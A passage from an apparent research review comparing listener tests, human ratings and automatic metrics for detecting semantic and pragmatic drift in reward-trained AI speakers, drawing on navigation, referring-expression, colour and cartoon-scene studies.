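A listener test can detect a change of meaning only if the change affects which candidate listeners choose. This is easy to calculate for the pictures in the study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues. Each picture showed one, two or three copies of one of three shapes, in one of three colours, which gave 27 possible pictures. The listener had to tell the target from three distractors.

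Suppose a speaker's labels still convey shape and colour but no longer convey number. If the distractors are drawn at random from the other 26 pictures, a listener who understands the rest of the label will still succeed about 89% of the time, because the distractors seldom include a picture with the same shape and colour. With the same labels, the success rate drops to one in three if the distractors always include the two pictures that differ from the target only in number.

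Something similar may have happened in the study itself. When two language models played together, only 62% of their final labels were distinct, compared with 84% for pairs of people, yet the models still communicated reliably. The researchers suggested that the distractors may not have required very specific labels, so the models could reuse one label for several pictures without much penalty.

Researchers can control the difficulty by choosing distractors that resemble the target. In a second game, where the candidates were English sentences and the messages were in German, Gupta and colleagues used only distractors whose similarity to the target, measured with a language model, passed a fixed threshold. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* picked one photograph at random and drew three others, favoring similar ones. The researchers varied how strongly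 similarity counted to produce sets at five levels of difficulty.

Choosing distractors for their general similarity to the target is a rather imprecise way to find drift. If a researcher suspects that a word has lost its meaning, the best distractor differs from the target only in what that word should convey. For "the box with the red label", this would be the same box with a blue label. For "a black dog", it would be a similar scene with a real dog in it.

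The game should not be too hard. If people can barely tell the candidates apart, human messages will fail too, and the normalised score becomes unstable. With four candidates and a ceiling of 35%, the denominator is only 0.10, so an error of five points in the speaker's success rate would move the score by 0.5.

### When listeners learn the speaker's code

People can learn an unfamiliar code quickly if they keep playing with the same partner. Kouwenhoven and colleagues first taught people nonsense labels, such as "watopo", for 15 of their pictures. After two rounds of study, participants recognised the right label about half the time and reproduced it exactly only 10% of the time. Pairs then played four rounds of the game, taking turns to describe and choose. Their success rose from 52% in the first round to 80% in the last, largely because they replaced the labels they had learned with new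 ones of their own.

Another 15 people played the same game with Llama 3 70B, a language model, and reached about 66%. The researchers updated a vocabulary list in the model's prompt as the game went on, so both sides could adapt. These pairs' final labels resembled those of human pairs more than those of model pairs. The pairs started with almost no shared language, yet by the end people understood most of what the model sent. If a speaker started such a game with a private code, people might well learn enough of it that the test would miss the drift.

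*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* studied this kind of learning in ordinary English. Speakers described the same four pictures in five blocks of four trials. After every guess, the listener found out which picture had been the target. The researchers kept 126 games with photographs and 120 with tangrams, abstract figures made from simple geometric pieces.

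The speaker trained for both success and brevity shortened its messages by 41% over a game with photographs, while people's success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition of a picture, people had also become 52% faster at responding to its messages about photographs and 35% faster for tangrams. In the last block, they were clearly faster with this speaker than with the comparison speakers, which had not learned to adapt.

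The conventions in these games were harmless because the speaker and the listener developed them together. The speaker might begin with a detailed description of a figure and drop "with triangle tail" once the listener no longer needed it. But the final messages would be poor evidence of what the words mean to anyone else. A new listener who received only those messages might do much worse, though the study did not test this.

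Feedback makes such learning easy. Suppose a speaker uses "punk" for "child". A listener who chooses the wrong picture and is then shown the correct one will probably get the next "punk" right. After 20 trials, the speaker's average success rate may look fairly high even though no listener understood the word at first.

Expectations about a speaker may last much longer than one session. In *Communicative predictions can overrule linguistic priors*, German speakers adapted to the kinds of sentence a particular person preferred, and nine months later those expectations returned almost immediately. *Probabilistic adaptation of language comprehension for individual speakers* (2025) found that brain responses to statements that did not fit the speaker depended on how common such statements were. A test with many strange messages may therefore change how people process each one. Familiarity can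 also affect what a phrase refers to. *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences* notes that an expression that seems ambiguous may be fully informative to people who have been talking for a while.

Gupta and colleagues tried to keep participants from learning an agent's private conventions, such as consistently calling cats "onions". Participants did not know which agent they were playing with and never played two games in a row with the same one. A stricter design would show each person only a few messages from any one speaker, give no feedback, and recruit new people for the test after training.

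If repeated play is unavoidable, the researcher should report success for each trial, because the earliest trials show most clearly what the words convey to an outsider. If success rises later, people may be learning the speaker's code or just getting used to the pictures. A second group, acting on human messages about the same pictures, can help distinguish these explanations. If only the group with the trained speaker improves, its members are probably learning the code.

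### Why a correct action may not mean understanding

The normalised score allows for lucky guesses on average, but it can't be used to tell which results were lucky. Suppose four people each receive "the box near the door" and have two boxes to choose from. One time in sixteen, all four will open the red box by chance. Among 100 messages as ambiguous as this one, about six would appear perfectly clear. A researcher who wants to study individual messages should use more listeners for each or retest the ones that appear clear.

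People also use common sense to repair faulty messages. A listener who reads about a black dog crossing the road will probably choose the picture of a black bear if no other candidate shows a large black animal. Adding a picture of a black dog to the distractors would expose the wrong word. One agent in the study by Gupta and colleagues produced "A group of people with roller skates road car road car", which is ungrammatical, but a person could easily find the right photograph. Listener tests are therefore poor at detecting structural drift, and they miss semantic drift whenever listeners can infer the intended meaning from context.

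In practical tasks, people can fill in some of what a message leaves out by looking around. Novices in the robot study who had to fetch an object saw each room's name when they entered it, so they could find some of the missing information. Their success was not significantly different from that of experts with human requests, but the gap was 21 points with the models' requests, the largest of the four tasks. Exploration therefore did not reliably make up for the missing information.

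A listener test cannot detect drift in any part of the message that the task does not depend on. Suppose the speaker sends "the box with the red label, which is empty". If the listener opens the box with the red label, the trial counts as a success, whether or not the speaker still uses "empty" in its ordinary sense. To find out, the researcher would have to ask the listener what is in the box before they open it, or set a task that requires different actions for empty and full boxes.

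## What happens when the same messages are rated and acted on

Anyone who runs only a rating test is assuming that people will understand the higher-rated speaker better. A few studies collected both ratings and actions for the same messages, so their results can be used to check this assumption. None compared a speaker before and after reward training, so their evidence about drift is indirect. Several did include messages that were false, ambiguous or badly worded.

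### Following directions through a building

Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, asked 37 people to follow written directions through virtual buildings made from panoramic photographs. They made 11,886 attempts, with three people trying each instruction. After each attempt, they answered the question "Do you think there are mistakes in the instruction?" on a scale from 1 ("Way too many mistakes to follow") to 5 ("No mistakes, very very easy to follow").

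On one set of 340 routes, the researchers compared seven sources of instructions. Two, Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop, were neural models trained on human directions. The third was Crafty, a program that fills in sentence templates. People wrote the fourth set of instructions, and the researchers made three damaged copies of it. In one copy they swapped direction words, such as "left" and "right" or "inside" and "outside". In another they swapped objects and rooms, such as "bedroom" and "bathroom". In the last they removed, repeated or reordered phrases.

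| Source of the instructions | Average words | Rating (1–5) | Reached the goal | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 4.25 | 75.1% | 53.9 |
| People, with phrases removed, repeated or reordered | 52 | 3.85 | 62.6% | 58.0 |
| People, with direction words swapped | 55 | 3.67 | 58.9% | 61.0 |
| People, with objects and rooms swapped | 55 | 3.33 | 51.3% | 62.7 |
| EnvDrop | 22 | 3.83 | 47.7% | 42.1 |
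| Crafty | 71 | 3.48 | 43.6% | 69.6 |
| Speaker-Follower | 25 | 3.64 | 42.3% | 42.6 |

The same instructions ranked best by rating and by success rate, and the two measures put 16 of the 21 pairs in the same order. The clearest mismatch involves EnvDrop. Listeners rated its instructions above human instructions with swapped directions, 3.83 to 3.67, but reached the goal 11 percentage points less often when following EnvDrop's. Each source had about 1,020 attempts, so this gap is probably not due to chance. Crafty and Speaker-Follower also swap places, but their success rates differ by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance.

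Swapping "left" and "right" deliberately creates semantic drift. Anyone relying on the ratings would have preferred EnvDrop to a speaker that mixed up its directions, even though more people got lost with EnvDrop.

This has innocent explanations. The question was about mistakes, and the altered instructions contained mistakes by design. A listener could notice a wrong "left", work out the route anyway and then correctly report a mistake. Length also matters, because a 55-word instruction has more room for a visible error than a 22-word one. A short instruction can fail because it leaves out a turn, which may not look like a mistake.

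The listeners had also just tried to follow the instructions they were rating. Those who knew they had got lost had good reason to give a low mark, which should have brought the ratings closer to the success rates. People who had only read the instructions would have had less evidence to judge by, unless they could also see the correct route. Ratings from an ordinary test might therefore differ from listeners' success rates even more than these did.

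Ratings and success rates agree much better among the four sets that people originally wrote, which were similar in length and style. The order of these sets is the same on both measures, and each 10-point drop in success rate came with a drop of 0.3 to 0.4 in the rating. At the same rate, the two neural models and Crafty would have been rated roughly half a point lower. Listeners apparently judged damage well when the style stayed the same but overrated the machine-written instructions.

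That is a problem for tests of drift, because reward training can change a speaker's style and meanings at the same time. In the clicking study, for example, training made one speaker's descriptions much shorter, so any change in ratings after training could easily reflect the new length.

### What success cost the listeners

People can often succeed with a poor instruction by working harder, so Zhao and colleagues also measured effort. One of their measures gives less credit for a roundabout route. Each attempt scores

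S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ),

where S is 1 if the listener reached the goal and 0 otherwise, ℓ is the length of the shortest route and p is the distance the listener travelled. Someone who reached the goal after walking twice as far as necessary would score 0.5.

The average, multiplied by 100, was 64.7 for human instructions, 47.9 for those with swapped directions and 40.0 for EnvDrop. Dividing each average by its success rate shows how direct the successful attempts were. The result was about 0.86 for the original human instructions and 0.81 for those with swapped directions, so people who succeeded despite the swaps took slightly less direct routes.

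They also looked around more at the starting point, viewing 40.6% of the surrounding scene with swapped directions and 39.9% with EnvDrop, compared with 35.8% with the human instructions. Time is again harder to interpret, because the instructions differed in length and some people may have given up early on bad ones. Among the four human-written sets, which hardly varied in length, listeners took longer on the sets where they succeeded less often.

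Practice doesn't seem to explain why so many listeners succeeded on instructions with swapped words. The researchers mixed altered and unaltered instructions without telling listeners which were which, and performance stayed flat as listeners worked through more examples.

### Which human result should a metric predict?

Zhao and colleagues used the same data to check automatic metrics against both human measures. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. They compared nine sets of instructions, the seven in the table plus two from the neural models on other routes.

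BLEU and three other reference-overlap metrics did not usefully predict success. The 90% interval for BLEU was −0.22 to 0.39. EnvDrop's instructions scored 24.5 on BLEU and the new human ones scored 9.9, presumably because EnvDrop had learned the style of the reference instructions. SPICE, which compares the objects and relations two texts mention, did better. Its interval was 0.44 to 0.78 for success adjusted for route length and 0.56 to 0.83 for ratings, but it was not clearly reliable for plain success, where the interval was −0.06 to 0.61.

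Predicting the result for a single instruction was harder, and all the correlations were weak. One metric was the average score of three models that tried to follow each instruction in place of a human listener. It had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24 with people's success, but only 0.10 to 0.14 with their ratings. A model that the researchers trained to judge whether an instruction matched a route showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.17 for success and 0.19 to 0.23 for ratings. A developer choosing between these two metrics would therefore pick a different one depending on whether they used people's success or their ratings as the standard.

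### Small differences in ratings

Wang, Montgomery and colleagues (2021), in *Less is More*, repeated the navigation task with 70 people in India and a better instruction generator. On 783 routes, the six sources ranked in almost the same order by rating as by success rate. Success rates ranged from 41.7% to 74.9%, but ratings only from 4.0 to 4.5. Two sources were both rated 4.2, even though people succeeded 57.8% of the time with one and 64.9% with the other. When ratings are this close together, rounding them could hide a drop of several percentage points in success.

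Ratings from different groups of people are also hard to compare. Both navigation studies tested EnvDrop on the same 783 routes. Its success rates were similar, at 42.3% and 41.7%, but its average rating was 3.70 in the earlier study and 4.0 in the later one. Success rates can shift too. Speaker-Follower's rose from 35.8% to 42.0%. This is another reason to have the same people assess messages from before and after training.

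These navigation models are far weaker than current language models. The more recent robot game of 2026 also measured both ratings and task success. Ekpo and colleagues asked listeners about clarity, usefulness and workload. Clearer requests were associated with lower workload for both the experts, who could see the reference information, and the novices. But with human-written requests, experts succeeded in 76.2% of trials and novices in only 47.9%. Clarity ratings therefore have to come from people with the same information as the intended listener, because a request that experts rate as clear may be one that only they can use.

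### Picking out a picture

In *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, Belz and Gatt (2008) compared 15 programs that chose which features to mention when describing a person or a piece of furniture. Participants read a description and clicked on the picture they thought it meant. Belz and Gatt ran this test twice, each time with 30 people and 2,250 trials. In the second experiment, participants read the description before calling up the pictures, so that reading time could be measured separately from the time needed to find the target.

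The study compared listeners' performance with how closely each description resembled a human one, but did not collect ratings. BLEU, which measures this resemblance, had a correlation of 0.04 with the time listeners needed to find the target and −0.08 with their errors. The only significant correlation linked greater similarity to worse performance. Programs that scored higher on NIST, a version of BLEU that gives more weight to rare phrases, produced descriptions that took longer to read.

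The failure of textual similarity to predict errors is weaker evidence against it than its failure to predict speed. Every description fitted only its target, and error rates in the second experiment ranged from 1.3% to 7.3%, with no significant difference between programs, so there was little difference in accuracy for any measure to predict. The programs did differ significantly in speed.

Gatt, Belz and Kow (2009), in *The TUNA-REG Challenge 2009*, added the missing ratings. Eight postgraduate students saw seven pictures, with the target framed in red, and a description of the target. They judged how well the description read and how easily an imagined person, who could see the same pictures but didn't know which was the target, would find it. They gave both ratings with a slider, and the researchers converted its position to a number from 1 to 100.

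Sixteen other people saw the pictures without the red frame, heard the same descriptions from a synthetic voice, and clicked on a picture. Each source received 112 ratings of each kind and 112 clicks.

| Source of the descriptions | Clarity rating | Correct picture | Fluency rating | Seconds to click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPH | 84.1 | 96% | 85.8 | 3.07 |
| USP-EACH | 77.7 | 90% | 84.2 | 3.07 |
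| NIL-UCM-EvoTAP | 76.2 | 88% | 62.0 | 3.16 |
| NIL-UCM-ValuesCBR | 72.3 | 87% | 59.4 | 3.26 |
| NIL-UCM-EvoCBR | 63.7 | 81% | 55.4 | 3.36 |
| IS-FP-GT | 59.5 | 68% | 66.2 | 3.17 |
| People, second set | 74.6 | 83% | 73.4 | 3.46 |
| People, first set | 70.4 | 91% | 71.5 | 3.52 |

The six programs ranked in the same order on clarity ratings and listeners' accuracy, with a correlation of 0.95. Fluency correlated less strongly with accuracy, at 0.50, which was not significant, but listeners responded faster to the more fluent programs.

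The raters also found that IS-FP-GT described people well and furniture badly. Its clarity rating was 88.8 for people, the highest of any source, and 30.1 for furniture, the lowest. A developer could have found this problem from the ratings alone. The listener test showed the same pattern, with listeners choosing the right person 89% of the time and the right piece of furniture only 46% of the time.

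The human-written descriptions don't fit the pattern as well. The first set ranked second of the eight sources for accuracy but sixth for clarity. Going by the published averages, including both human sets lowers the correlation between clarity and accuracy to about 0.87. The correlation between fluency and response time weakens from −0.89 to about −0.37, because raters found the human descriptions fairly fluent but listeners responded to them most slowly.

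Even so, this is the best evidence here that a well-designed rating test can predict what listeners will do. The test probably worked better than the navigation ratings because raters could see the target and the distractors, and because they were asked about a listener who did not know the answer. The descriptions were also short enough to check against seven pictures in a few seconds, whereas to check directions through several rooms, a rater almost has to walk the route.

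### Judging what an expression refers to

In *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024) tried to improve ratings by giving raters an extra task. They studied programs that choose how to refer to things in a short text, for example whether to repeat "AWH Engineering College" or write "the school". In 2022, they had asked people to rate such texts and found hardly any difference between neural models, a simple set of rules and human writers. They suspected that raters had paid too little attention to the expressions because they only had to read a paragraph and score it.

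In the new study, 128 people read 240 versions of these texts, with eight people per version. They first said whether each expression referred to the intended thing, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". They then rated the text's clarity, grammar and coherence from 1 to 7, and suggested a better wording for any expression they found poor. The researchers counted full names as successful without asking about them.

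| Source of the expressions | Clarity in 2022 | Clarity in 2024 | Counted as referring correctly | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.82 | 5.17 | 94.6% | 20.4% |
| Simple rules | 5.71 | 4.78 | 99.4% | 28.4% |
| Older machine learning | 5.67 | 4.79 | 94.1% | 26.5% |
| First neural model | 5.68 | 4.49 | 80.8% | 27.3% |
| Second neural model | 5.66 | 4.40 | 81.5% | 30.9% |

The human texts now received significantly better ratings than those of every program. On topics missing from the training data, the neural models also did clearly worse than the other two programs, with clarity ratings of about 4.0, compared with nearly 5 for the rule-based program and the older machine-learning program. When participants judged reference on these topics, they accepted only 66% and 71% of the neural models' expressions, but more than 99% of those from the other two programs.

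Across all the texts, the two kinds of judgement ranked the sources differently. The simple rule-based program came first for reference but well below people for clarity. It mostly repeated full names and used pronouns for the rest, so readers seldom had to wonder what an expression meant. They still rewrote more than a quarter of its expressions, because a paragraph that keeps repeating "AWH Engineering College" is easy to follow but unpleasant to read.

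Four of Chen and colleagues' five predictions held in their tests. The new ratings differed by source and were lower than in 2022. Clarity ratings were higher for texts with more successful expressions and lower for texts with more rewritten ones. The researchers had also expected people familiar with a text's main subject to be more critical, but familiarity made no significant difference.

The number of successful expressions explained less than 1% of the variation in clarity ratings, and the number of "yes" answers explained barely more. Rewriting explained 8% to 9% of the variation in each rating. The counts may have explained so little partly because they were not proportions, since a long text can contain many successful expressions and several bad ones. Even so, nobody could tell from these clarity ratings which expressions had failed.

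The extra questions may also not have caused the change since 2022. The researchers did not randomly assign people to rate with or without them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Questions that invite people to look for faults could also lower the scores of good and bad texts alike. Clarity scores fell by 0.65 points for the human texts and by 0.88 to 1.26 points for the programs' texts, which suggests that participants rated more harshly and also distinguished more between the texts.

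The researchers asked questions such as whether "the school" referred to AWH Engineering College, which gave readers the correct answer. A reader who would have guessed wrong could look back at the paragraph and decide that the college was a reasonable interpretation, so none of this was a listener test. To test understanding, the researchers could have asked which organisation had 250 employees.

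Judgements of reference can also be too strict. Some participants rejected "Essex County" in favour of "Essex County, New York", although the shorter name identified the place. Others changed "Elizabeth II" to "Charles III" because the text was out of date. Both edits are sensible, but they are weak evidence of whether a reader knew who or what the writer meant.

### Reading an AI model's reasoning

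A listener test can also use text that a model writes for itself. Developers often read the steps of a model's reasoning to find out how it reached an answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier steps influenced a later one.

The researchers tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school mathematics problems. They removed one sentence from a model's reasoning, kept the rest, and had the model write a later step again. If the new step had a clearly different meaning, the missing sentence had influenced it. They switched off random sampling, so nothing except the deletion could change the result. Another model judged whether the meaning had changed, and its judgements were correct in all 200 cases the researchers checked by hand.

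Eighty people then answered 50 questions. Each question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the marked step, and showed how the step would begin without that sentence. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Their accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen-3.

One example concerns a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The marked step, "Each sprint is 60 meters," depended on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model went on to something else. Removing the seemingly more obvious source, an earlier sentence that restates the problem and includes the distance, made no such difference, presumably because the distance was still in the original problem.

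The example also shows that the test is narrow, since participants may have understood the arithmetic and still failed to predict how a deletion would affect the model's next sentence. The study did not include reasoning written by people, so it can't show how much of the difficulty is specific to AI. The low score is good evidence that people misjudge how a model uses its own text, but much weaker evidence that the individual words have changed their meaning.

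Levy and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the reasoning, so the study can't show whether the model they would have rated higher was also easier to understand. They did ask participants how well they expected to do, but neither these expectations nor the time spent on a question was significantly related to participants' scores. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct on only 40% of those questions.

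### Where each test has the advantage

Ratings are most useful when the fault doesn't affect what the listener does. A speaker that sends "Open the red box, if you can manage that" will get a perfect score in a listener test, since everyone will open the right box, but a rater can report that the message is rude. In the study by Chen and colleagues, participants changed "Alan Shepard" to "Mr. Alan Shepard" for politeness and replaced "he" with "they" where they thought the pronoun should be neutral. These edits didn't change who was being referred to, so an identification test could not have detected them.

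Ratings also work for messages that have no single correct response. When an agent writes condolences or career advice, the listener has no target to pick and often no action that would prove they understood. A researcher can turn part of such a message into a task, such as asking which of two jobs the agent recommended, but the answer will not show whether the advice was tactful or complete. Raters can judge those qualities directly, and can compare two versions even when neither is correct or incorrect.

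Listener tests work better than ratings when people misunderstand a message without realising it. Someone who wrongly takes "the box near the door" to mean the blue box may find the phrase clear and rate it highly for clarity. Asking more people may not help if most of them make the same wrong assumption, as they often did with the models' reasoning. In a listener test, that person would have to open a box, and choosing the blue one would reveal the mistake.

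## Whether people catch shifts in implied meaning that automatic metrics miss

Automatic scores that ignore the distractors cannot detect the ambiguity of a fluent, true message such as "the box near the door". Whether people detect it depends on what they have to do with the message. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this most directly.

### A game with cartoon scenes

The test images came from Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 cartoon pictures, many showing two children called Mike and Jenny. Each picture had about six captions written by people. Every round had one distractor, so a blind guess would be right half the time. There were 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult pairs, in which the two pictures were more alike.

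The researchers first tested how well two people could communicate using the existing captions. On difficult pairs, listeners found the target 81% of the time when the human speaker sent one of the target's captions at random, and 97% of the time when the speaker could see the distractor and choose the caption. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds, but the captions evidently contained enough information to identify the target when the speaker chose well.

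The model speakers were small neural networks that differed in how they learned from human language and the game's reward. One started with no language and learned to use 100 arbitrary symbols from the reward alone. The captioner learned only by imitating human captions. The fine-tuned versions were captioners trained further on the reward, with or without a penalty for moving away from their original language. A mixed speaker learned from captions and reward at the same time. Two "choosers" left the captioner unchanged, had it generate 20 captions, and learned only which one to send. One scored each caption against both pictures together, and the other predicted which picture a listener would pick.

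People gave 400 judgements for each speaker. To keep them from adapting to one speaker's habits, the researchers held three sessions and mixed messages from similar speakers in each. However, the captioner and its fine-tuned versions were in different sessions, so some of the difference between them may be due to the sessions. The table shows success on the difficult pairs. The fixed listener had learned beforehand from well-chosen human captions.

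| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, reward only | 98% | not reported | 50% |
| Captioner, no reward | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Captioner fine-tuned on reward | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing its language | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Mixed, with little weight on captions | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Chooser, direct score | 92% | 81% | 81% |
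| Chooser, predicts the listener | 83% | 84% | 86% |

The speaker that learned from scratch did best of all with its own partner, but people did no better than chance with its messages. Those messages were arbitrary symbols, so no human test was needed to show that they weren't English. Fine-tuning on the reward is the more relevant case. It raised the joint listener's success from 77% to 82% while people's fell from 78% to 62%, so the listener gap grew from about zero to 20 points. But an automatic score would have caught this too, because some of the messages had broken down into strings like "it is camping camping", and a language model gave them a far lower probability than it gave the captioner's.

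The direct-score chooser's result is harder to dismiss because its partner beat people by 11 points even though its messages were mostly fluent. But the chooser sometimes used "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree", which misdescribes the picture. Part of the 11-point gap may therefore be semantic drift rather than a shift in implied meaning, and the two cannot be separated using the results in the table.

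### When every message is a human caption

To separate them, Lazaridou and colleagues took the direct-score chooser and replaced the 20 generated captions with captions people had written for the target. Every message was then fluent English and true of the picture, and the speaker could only choose which caption to send. They then let the reward change more and more of the two agents.

| What the reward could change | Joint listener | People | Listener gap |
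|---|---|---|---|
| The choice of caption | 88% | 92% | −4 points |
| Also how the speaker processes pictures | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| Also how the listener processes pictures | 96% | 88% | 8 points |

As the agents got better at the game, people found it harder to follow. Reference-overlap metrics could not have detected this, because every message was identical to one of the reference captions and would have received a perfect score in all three rows. A likelihood metric could have relied only on the differences between ordinary captions.

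One test example shows how this could happen. The speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures, so people had to guess, but the joint listener picked the target. The researchers suggest that the speaker and joint listener had come to use the sentence for something more than it says, perhaps that Mike's hat is yellow or that the picture is slightly darker. They did not establish which, and the listener could also have picked the right picture by luck, since there were only two.

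The four-point fall in people's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because a difference that size would arise by chance about 6% of the time if each version received 400 judgements, as in the main test. The listener gap grew by 12 points, which is too much to attribute to chance, but eight of those points came from the joint listener's improvement. In the last version, that listener was also learning to process the pictures differently, and the researchers do not report checking whether better image processing alone explained its improvement. The experiment is still the best evidence that meaning can drift while every sentence stays human, though the size of the drift remains uncertain.

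Human success rates alone can hide drift. People succeeded 81% of the time when a simple program sent a random human caption, and 88% of the time with the most heavily trained speaker. A researcher who compared only those two figures would correctly conclude that reward training had made the messages clearer, but would miss that the speaker had probably also picked up a private convention. The speaker had learned to avoid useless captions, which helped people more than the convention hurt them. The convention shows up only in comparison with the joint listener, or with a version of the speaker that had less freedom to drift.

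Training with the fixed listener instead of the joint one reduced the problem for some speakers. People's success with the direct-score chooser, again using generated captions, rose from 81% to 86%, and with the penalised fine-tuned speaker from 69% to 75%. With the mixed speaker, it fell from 71% to 68%. The fixed listener reached 93% with the direct-score chooser, seven points more than people.

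### What the automatic scores did predict

Some automatic scores in this study predicted whether people understood a message. For each of nine speakers, the researchers compared the scores of messages that people had understood with the scores of those they had not. The share of words in common with human captions predicted understanding for six speakers, and the share of three-word phrases in common predicted it for five. The probability of the message under a general language model predicted it for three. The probability of the message given the picture, which the researchers had proposed as a measure of semantic drift, predicted it for none.

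Overlap probably helps because a caption that shares most of its words with human ones is less likely to be false. That is a reason to keep measuring it, but it doesn't help with a true message that fits both pictures. As in the navigation studies, the score also ranked two speakers in the wrong order, despite containing some information about human success. The mixed speaker shared 78% of its content words with human captions and the chooser that predicts its listener shared 76%, but people succeeded with 71% of the mixed speaker's messages and 86% of the chooser's.

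### Colour descriptions of known quality

Nobody knows in advance which of a drifting speaker's messages are ambiguous. Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2019), in *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, avoided this problem by having people write bad messages on purpose. In their game, the listener sees three patches of colour and has to find the one the speaker means. Crowdworkers wrote 1,343 ambiguous descriptions, which had to be true of the target but make it hard to pick out, such as "blue" for a dark blue patch next to a light blue one. Another 1,912 descriptions were good.

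To get misleading descriptions, the researchers chose their 360 sets of patches as 180 pairs. Both sets in a pair had the same three colours but a different target, so a good description of one target pointed to the wrong patch in the other set. This gave them 1,909 fluent, natural descriptions that were false of the target they were attached to.

They scored a message u by how much belief it gives the listener in the target t:

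M(u) = −log L(t | u),

where L(t | u) is the probability that the listener assigns to the target after receiving the message. A listener who is certain of the right patch gives a score of 0. One who is torn between two patches gives −log ½, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms, and the score grows without limit as the probability of the target approaches zero. The formula is a special case of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief that the speaker wants to produce and the belief that the listener ends up with, for a speaker who has exactly one target in mind.

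Newman and colleagues knew only which patch each person clicked, so they treated the click as a probability of 1 for that patch and 0 for the others. A wrong click would make M infinite, so they reported the probability of the target instead. They then used about 12,700 human choices to calculate how strongly each score correlated with the three levels of quality. The two model listeners were neural networks trained on earlier games between people.

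| Score | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|
| Human listeners | 0.70 |
| Model listener that interprets the words directly | 0.58 |
| Model listener that asks which target would have produced the words | 0.55 |
| METEOR, an overlap metric that accepts synonyms | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 |
| CIDEr | 0.40 |
| BLEU | 0.36 |

The correlation of 0.70 is better than it sounds. Even if people were always right with good descriptions, always wrong with misleading ones, and right half the time with ambiguous ones, the correlation would be only about 0.82, because each click is scored as either right or wrong, even for an ambiguous description.

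However, the human listeners had some help, because the researchers kept a newly written good description only if at least two of three people had found the target with it. Human success was therefore part of how they defined quality. The overlap metrics also had help, because their reference texts were good descriptions of the same targets. The ranking is still informative about semantic and pragmatic failures but, as with other listener tests, not about grammar.

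### Descriptions that are long, true and ambiguous

Those ambiguous messages were requested, but models that process both pictures and text produced many without being asked in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025). The researchers marked one object in each of 1,485 photographs and told the models to describe it so that someone else could find it. People did the same task, in writing or aloud. Listeners then saw the photograph without the mark and could click on an object, report that they couldn't find it, or report that several objects fitted the description.

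The last option, which the cartoon game lacks, lets listeners who notice an ambiguity report it instead of guessing. The researcher then learns why the message failed, and the success rates include fewer lucky guesses. When a description did identify the object, listeners marked the words that had helped them, and the researchers counted the rest as unhelpful.

| Source of the descriptions | Object found | Several objects fitted | Unhelpful words | BLEU | CLIPScore |
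|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, speaking | 92% | 1% | 9% | 66 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 24% | 90% | 7 | 81 |
| GPT-4o, told to be brief | 52% | 32% | 53% | 25 | 77 |
| LLaVA-7B | 39% | 40% | 87% | 13 | 79 |
| LLaVA-7B, told to be brief | 31% | 52% | 42% | 29 | 71 |
| CogVLM, told to be brief | 34% | 53% | 30% | 31 | 69 |

GPT-4o's ordinary descriptions were too long and not informative enough. Nine in ten words didn't help anyone find the object, and in a quarter of cases people thought the description fitted more than one thing. GPT-4o mostly had trouble choosing what to mention. People using its descriptions found the object 83% of the time when it was the only one of its kind in the photograph, but 48% of the time when there were several. With spoken human descriptions, they found it 94% and 92% of the time.

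BLEU scored the spoken human descriptions highest but was close to useless for ranking the models. Telling GPT-4o or LLaVA-7B to be brief raised its BLEU score sharply, because human descriptions are short, but people's success with the descriptions fell by eight or nine points. CogVLM had nearly the highest scores on most of the overlap metrics, yet only a third of its descriptions worked. CLIPScore, which measures how well a text fits a picture, ranked the models in the table more sensibly but scored all of GPT-4o's descriptions above the human ones. A long list of true details fits a picture very well even if it doesn't distinguish one dog from another.

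Nobody had trained these models with a partner in this game, so their ambiguity comes from poor description rather than a private convention. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models in the 2026 robot game also wrote requests that many people couldn't follow.

Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, looked at length and information separately. For each of 5,000 photographs with human captions, they had a model write a padded version of one caption, which added words but no content, and a combined version with details from five captions. They then used CLIPScore to rank all 5,000 pictures by how well each fitted a given description, rather than just scoring the description against its own picture. A description counted as more specific the closer its own picture came to the top.

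On average, the right picture ranked 12th for the combined captions, 27th for the original ones and 34th for the padded ones. Thirty people who compared pairs of descriptions also preferred the combined captions to padded ones of the same length. This was a small test of which descriptions people liked, and it doesn't show that they would have found the right picture more often with the combined captions.

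The comparison with Ma and colleagues is still useful because both studies used CLIPScore. The metric can't detect ambiguity when it is computed on the target alone. Including the distractors would expose the problem, since "Mike has a hat" would fit both cartoon pictures about equally well. The usual metrics therefore miss this kind of failure mainly because of the inputs researchers choose, and a developer could flag many ambiguous messages automatically before paying any listeners. This check has its own weaknesses, including CLIP's known difficulty with spatial relations such as "near the door". It also can't show that a trained partner understands more than the words convey.

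### When the task hides the ambiguity

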